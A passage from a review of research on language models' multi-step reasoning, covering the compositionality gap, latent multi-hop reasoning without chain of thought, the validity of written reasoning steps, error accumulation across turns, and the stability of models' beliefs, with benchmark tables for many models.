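2. Fixed rules turn the answers into a risk of bias for each of five areas, such as missing data. The risk is low, high or "some concerns".
3. The trial's overall risk is generally that of its worst area.

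The researchers ran 626 assessments of 201 trials. On the conditional questions, they checked whether a model answered "not applicable" exactly when its earlier answers required it. For each area, they compared the model's direct judgment with the judgment obtained by applying the rules to its own answers. Both scores therefore measure self-consistency, not accuracy.

| | Conditional questions | Single area | All five areas, if errors were independent | All five areas | All levels |
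|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 47% | 46.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 36% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 29% | 31.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 26% | 28.1% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 32% | 37.1% | 18.9% |

The scores in the last column are low mainly because the separate judgments in all five areas have to be right together. The middle column, which multiplies each model's scores for the five areas, is close to the observed result for most of the models. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to errors that build up over successive steps, but none of the five areas depends on the judgment in another.

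The scores also did not fall steadily from level to level. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.9 per cent on the conditional questions, 87.6 per cent on the areas and 99.6 per cent on the overall risk. The last step only requires taking the worst result, whereas the rules for the areas combine several answers and vary in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's consistency was 58 per cent on departures from the planned treatment, the area with the most questions, and at least 88 per cent on each of the others. Having a program apply the rules instead of asking the model for its judgment improved accuracy by 2 to 24 per cent, depending on the model.

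### Why branching may be harder than a chain

In a straight chain, a single rule leads from each statement to the next, so a reasoner never has to choose a direction. In a network it does, and some choices lead nowhere or to a different conclusion. In LogicGraph, a premise that one proof needs can be a distraction in another. This may be why models do worse on LogicGraph than on straight chains, where many scored perfectly at 128 steps, although the straight-chain tests also allowed shortcuts.

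A reasoner also has to keep more in mind when a conclusion has several premises. Suppose every inference needs two premises and the tree has six levels. A reasoner who works through one branch at a time may have to keep as many as six intermediate conclusions for later use, compared with one in a chain. The tree also contains 63 inferences, while a chain of the same depth has six, so there are many more chances to make a mistake.

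*MM-CondChain* (2026) separates the number of steps from the difficulty of each one. Models followed nested instructions about a picture, continuing only if each condition was true. Simple conditions had at most two logical operators, such as "and" or "not", while complex ones had at least four, with some nested inside others. Each score below combines the model's accuracy when every condition holds with its accuracy when one fails, using an average in which a large gap between the two lowers the score.

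| | Complex, depth 2 | Complex, depth 4 | Complex, depth 6 | Simple, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.5 | 52.6 | 43.6 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 34.8 |

Scores fell with depth for all three models. For two of them, though, simplifying the conditions at depth 6 raised scores slightly more than cutting the depth to 2. Complex conditions also require a model to notice more details in the picture, so some of the difference may come from vision rather than logic.

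None of these studies compares a chain and a tree with the same premises, wording and number of inferences. Seven inferences can form a chain seven steps deep or a full tree three steps deep. Comparing models' performance on the two would suggest whether branching or depth hurts it more.

### Scores for later models

The closest results for newer models come from LLMEval, a project that tests language models, in May 2026. Its harder set has 190 logic problems with about five parts each:

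| Thinking mode | Parts correct | Whole problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 68.4% | 32.6% |

If mistakes on the parts of a problem were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get every part right in about 26 per cent of problems and GPT-5.4 Pro in about 15 per cent. Both did better than that, so their mistakes seem to cluster in certain problems. These models date from the first half of 2026, and the scores don't show how later releases would perform. The scores also don't separate results by depth.

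LogiConBench and LogicGraph supply the relevant statements in the prompt, so they do not test a model's own beliefs. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a benchmark of 3,200 test suites that present premises and conclusions to a model in separate conversations, including chains of several steps. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* similarly uses 493 sets of related questions. The 18 models it tested often accepted each link in a chain but rejected the conclusion. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without a reasoning mode, was the most consistent, ahead of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3.

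## Whether beliefs stay consistent as a model writes out its reasoning

A model that accepts every step of an argument may still reject the conclusion when asked about it in a separate conversation. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may help. On questions with four steps, it raised the scores of four recent models by 18 to 28 percentage points. But the written steps are not always valid, and they do not stop a model from giving conflicting answers to separate questions.

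### Knowing two facts without joining them

A small model may answer correctly that *Hamlet* is set in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, yet answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with defining this *compositionality gap* in 2023, where models answer both single questions correctly but fail the question that joins them. This is a failure of self-consistency at depth 2, because the two single answers imply a different answer to the joined question.

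*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 pairs of facts. Each model correctly answered at least 39 of the 40 questions about single facts, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 questions that joined the two facts in a pair, depending on the model and the wording. When the models got a joined question wrong, they typically gave the middle fact instead of the final answer.

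The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer does not show that a model can recall a fact reliably, so some apparent failures to combine facts may be failures of recall. The paper counts a failure to combine facts only when the model has first passed checks on the separate facts and sub-questions.

Shortcuts can also make models look better than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models, for example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because it associates the actress with that country, without working out the year. The researchers therefore removed questions whose starting name and final answer might have appeared together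 in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year.

Part of the explanation is that a model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. According to research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the lower layers find the middle fact and the upper layers use it to find the answer. If the model identifies Denmark too late, it may already have passed the layers that could supply the capital. Larger models are better at finding the middle fact but hardly any better at using it. Writing down "Denmark" gets around the problem, because the word becomes part of the input and the model can start again from the first layer.

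Training also affects which facts a model can combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without written steps, the models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, or two invented facts that appeared together, but not two invented facts they had learned separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a similar limit in models trained on invented biographies. Extra training text that combined facts about some of the people helped the models answer new questions about those people, but not about anyone else.

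### Two, three and four hops without written steps

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on chains of real facts and required them to answer immediately. A two-hop question might be, "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" In some tests, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

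| Answered correctly | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The filler contains no intermediate results, so its benefit must come from the computation that the extra tokens allow. Some of the benefit of chain of thought may come from that computation too.

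The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked the answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

A comparison of two other sets of questions shows that one extra step can greatly lower a model's score. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, they scored 36.0 and 7.3 per cent. The two sets used similar facts, except that the second left out atomic numbers as starting facts.

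Recalling facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones.

Newer models can go further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, again without written steps. Four of these end in the same way: find the inventor after whom a capital's airport takes its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. They differ in how the question identifies the capital:

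| The capital in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with each added hop, although with only 50 attempts at each question, the difference between 70 and 62 per cent could easily be chance. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and the table comes from a selection of prompts that Subramani found instructive.

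Other estimates suggest a jump too. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, could, without written reasoning, do tasks that take a person about three minutes, and that this limit had been doubling roughly once a year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with especially large gains on tasks that require steps in sequence.

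Subramani suspects the cause is looping, in which a model passes information through some of its layers more than once, giving it several chances to recall each fact. OpenAI has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra could follow about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 without writing them out. On some long and simple tests, though, Astra may have used statistical tricks instead of following every step.

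### What written steps add

The four-step questions from Gu and colleagues allow a direct comparison between answers given immediately and answers given after written reasoning. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Whole question correct | Immediate answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
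| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Written reasoning helped most when the model already had the facts. Gu and colleagues grouped four-step questions by how many steps a model got wrong when it answered each one separately. When it got none wrong, it still answered only about 60 per cent of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning. That shortfall is the compositionality gap at four hops. Written reasoning raised the score by 21.9 points, closing roughly half of the gap. When the model got three steps wrong, written reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points).

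The gains were less dependable when the models had to supply the answer. Qwen3-Max's share of exact answers doubled from 17.8 to 36.0 per cent, but Gemini's rose by only half a percentage point, and Claude's fell from 20.7 to 14.8 per cent. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so these figures may understate the models' accuracy.

GPT-5.4's scores with and without written reasoning differ by almost 22 points, so it must have given different answers to the same question in more than a fifth of cases. If a model's belief is the answer it gives directly, chain of thought often changes that belief. The model may return to its old answer the next time someone asks for an immediate reply.

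### Replacing a step with the model's own answer

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested two kinds of consistency in GPT-3 and GPT-4 models.

*Compositional consistency* means that a model's final answer stays the same when its own answer to an intermediate step replaces that step. If a model says that 2 × 3 is 6, it should give the same answer to "(2 × 3) + (6 ÷ 2)" as to "6 + (6 ÷ 2)". *Hypothetical consistency* means that a model can predict what it would say in another context. For example, the researchers gave a model the start of a Wikipedia passage about a quilt from 1856 and asked it to pick out its own continuation from five options.

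The best models, GPT-4 and the GPT-3 model davinci-003, were compositionally consistent less than half the time on arithmetic. On a second task, turning questions about US geography into database queries, they were consistent less than 65 per cent of the time, even with more lenient scoring. GPT-4 did much better than davinci-003 on arithmetic, and more worked examples in the prompt helped every model on the geography task.

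The three smaller GPT-3 models did no better on hypothetical consistency than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Davinci-003 scored 26 to 31 per cent on Wikipedia passages and 30 to 37 per cent on everyday dialogue. Only GPT-4 did better with longer continuations, which should have been easier to recognise.

The arithmetic expressions had up to five levels of brackets, but Chen, Phang and colleagues combined all the levels into one score, so their results do not show whether deeper expressions caused more inconsistency. In about 90 per cent of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model answered the intermediate step correctly on its own but gave a different result when that step was part of a larger calculation.

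Their score also mixes consistency with correctness. Suppose a model believes that 2 × 3 is 7 and answers 10 both to "(2 × 3) + 3" and to "7 + 3". Its three answers are consistent, but the score counts this as a failure because the first answer is wrong. The more accurate models also had higher consistency scores, which is unsurprising given this way of scoring.

### When every option is correct

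A model's beliefs can be unstable even when its answers to ordinary test questions rarely change. Suppose a model chooses the right option 95 per cent of the time, both before and after a researcher adds some text to the conversation. Its two answers must then match at least 90 per cent of the time. This high agreement would mostly reflect the model's skill, and would be weak evidence of how easily text can sway it when it is unsure.

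Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They compare the model's beliefs before and after the context grows. A made-up example is a question that asks the model to choose a prime number from 3, 5, 7 and 11. If the model first favours 5 and later favours 11, and nothing added to the context justifies the change, its ability to recognise primes cannot explain the difference.

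A model's beliefs can change and still be consistent. If the added text says that the number must be greater than 6, a model that favoured 5 should switch to 7 or 11. Tsujimura and colleagues want a model's beliefs to change to match its written context, because otherwise the context is not a reliable record of its reasoning. Their method also separates failures of reasoning from biases. For instance, a model with a bias that made it always choose the first option would seem to have very stable beliefs.

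Tsujimura and colleagues report that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did improve consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical failures. The researchers call this seemingly contradictory and conclude that consistent beliefs do not necessarily go together with consistency on the surface. The extra training may have made the models' preferences follow the text more closely without making each inference more valid.

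An earlier test that allowed several correct answers had a different result. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), OpenAI models continued a number sequence and, in a separate prompt, gave the rule behind it. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the differences are 1, 2 and 3. More capable models were much more likely to give a continuation that matched their rule. But those models differed in their training as well as size, so the result is compatible with Tsujimura and colleagues' finding that the training text matters more than size.

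### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model chooses each new word based on everything in its context, including its own errors. Later steps may use a wrong intermediate result, and earlier mistakes may also make new ones more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment that tested the second possibility. The prompt assigned a number to each word in a list. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of the seven models in the first experiment, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

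To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a long conversation, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. The length of the conversation alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, which stayed almost perfect when all the past answers were correct. Errors in the past answers still made these models less accurate.

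Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on did not have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer back to their previous answers, and the conversation did not include their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without a thinking mode, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The Qwen3 result shows that thinking models can ignore mistakes in previous replies, but not that they recover from a mistake in the middle of one long chain of thought.

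Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that a model could do in a single reply. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80 per cent of the time were:

| | Additions in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

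If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one helped very little by comparison. A model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order, so these numbers do not measure how many steps of inference it can follow when each step depends on the last.

Other evidence suggests that earlier mistakes still affect newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved the same problems with and without earlier errors in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the success rate on a problem without earlier errors barely predicted the rate after two wrong replies (a correlation of 0.13), so the model could fail even problems it usually solved. The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

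In Gu and colleagues' four-step questions, written reasoning lowered the error rate at every step, but mistakes still carried over from one step to the next.

### Are the written steps valid?

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a logic solver to check the steps in models' written reasoning. For each step, the model had to state the premises it used, any background knowledge it relied on (such as "a father is a parent"), and its new conclusion. A language model translated these into formulas, and the solver checked whether the conclusion followed.

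The table shows results for ordinary chain of thought on three sets of logic problems. "Unverified" is the average share of steps that did not pass the solver's checks.

| | ProntoQA: correct | Unverified | ProofWriter: correct | Unverified | FOLIO: correct | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 11.2% | 100% | 24.6% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.0% | 64.3% | 88.4% | 65.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
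| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 15.1% | 54.3% | 37.5% | 69.0% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 nano answered every ProofWriter problem correctly, although about a quarter of its steps failed the check. If these failures were independent, all the steps would pass in only 24 per cent of its five-step solutions. Gemini 2.5 had far more unverified steps than GPT-4o mini on all three datasets, but more correct answers.

A valid step can go unverified because the translation into formulas may be wrong, the solver may fail to reach a decision, or the step may depend on something the model did not state. On ProntoQA, Gemini got 99 per cent of the answers right although two thirds of its steps were unverified, which would be unlikely if those steps were invalid.

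Hu and colleagues also used the checks to guide the models. Whenever a step scored too low, the model received a short description of what was wrong and tried again from that step. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3 to 79.9 per cent, and its share of unverified steps fell from 37.5 to 23.8 per cent. This suggests that catching a bad step early can prevent a wrong conclusion.

In other cases, accuracy fell even though the unverified share improved. Gemini 2.5's unverified share on FOLIO fell from 75.6 to 27.8 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.6 per cent. On LogiQA, a set of exam-style reasoning questions, GPT-4o mini's unverified share fell by 30 points and its accuracy by 7. Because the same kind of check both selects the steps and scores them, the unverified share would probably fall even if the models only learned to phrase their steps in a way the solver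 accepts.

Another possibility is that the answer does not always depend on the written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University in which replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps.

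### What writing keeps fixed

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether models can hold on to a choice they have not written down. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers and answered a second model's yes/no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers asked the model which number it had picked, but they did so in a copy of the conversation, so the reply never appeared in the main one.

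| | Turns on which the number changed | Conversations with a visible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| with reasoning | 54% | 29% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |
| with reasoning | 29% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| with reasoning | 71% | 0% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1 and Seed-1.6, reasoning made the hidden choice less stable but reduced the number of contradictions that the other player could see. The models could make each new answer fit the earlier ones without keeping to a single number. Reasoning made Claude's choice more stable in this game. In a version with animals and other things instead of numbers, it made Claude's choice less stable and DeepSeek's more stable. The choices stayed stable when the researchers included them in the conversation.

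Chain of thought can help with long inferences partly because a model that has written "the country is Denmark" can use that conclusion in its next step without having to recall it again. In a new conversation, the model no longer has that sentence and may reach a different conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports on 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. Leading models sometimes changed the facts or their method of comparison between the two questions to justify an answer they were already biased towards. The reasoning for each answer could look coherent on its own but contradict the reasoning for the other.

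A longer conversation does not necessarily make beliefs more stable either. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's political beliefs shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts that argued for the opposing position. Changing one's mind after reading an argument can be reasonable, so these shifts are not contradictions in themselves, but a model's conclusion in one conversation may conflict with what it says in another. Chain of thought makes intermediate conclusions easier to use within a single question, but it does not make a model's answers to separate questions agree.
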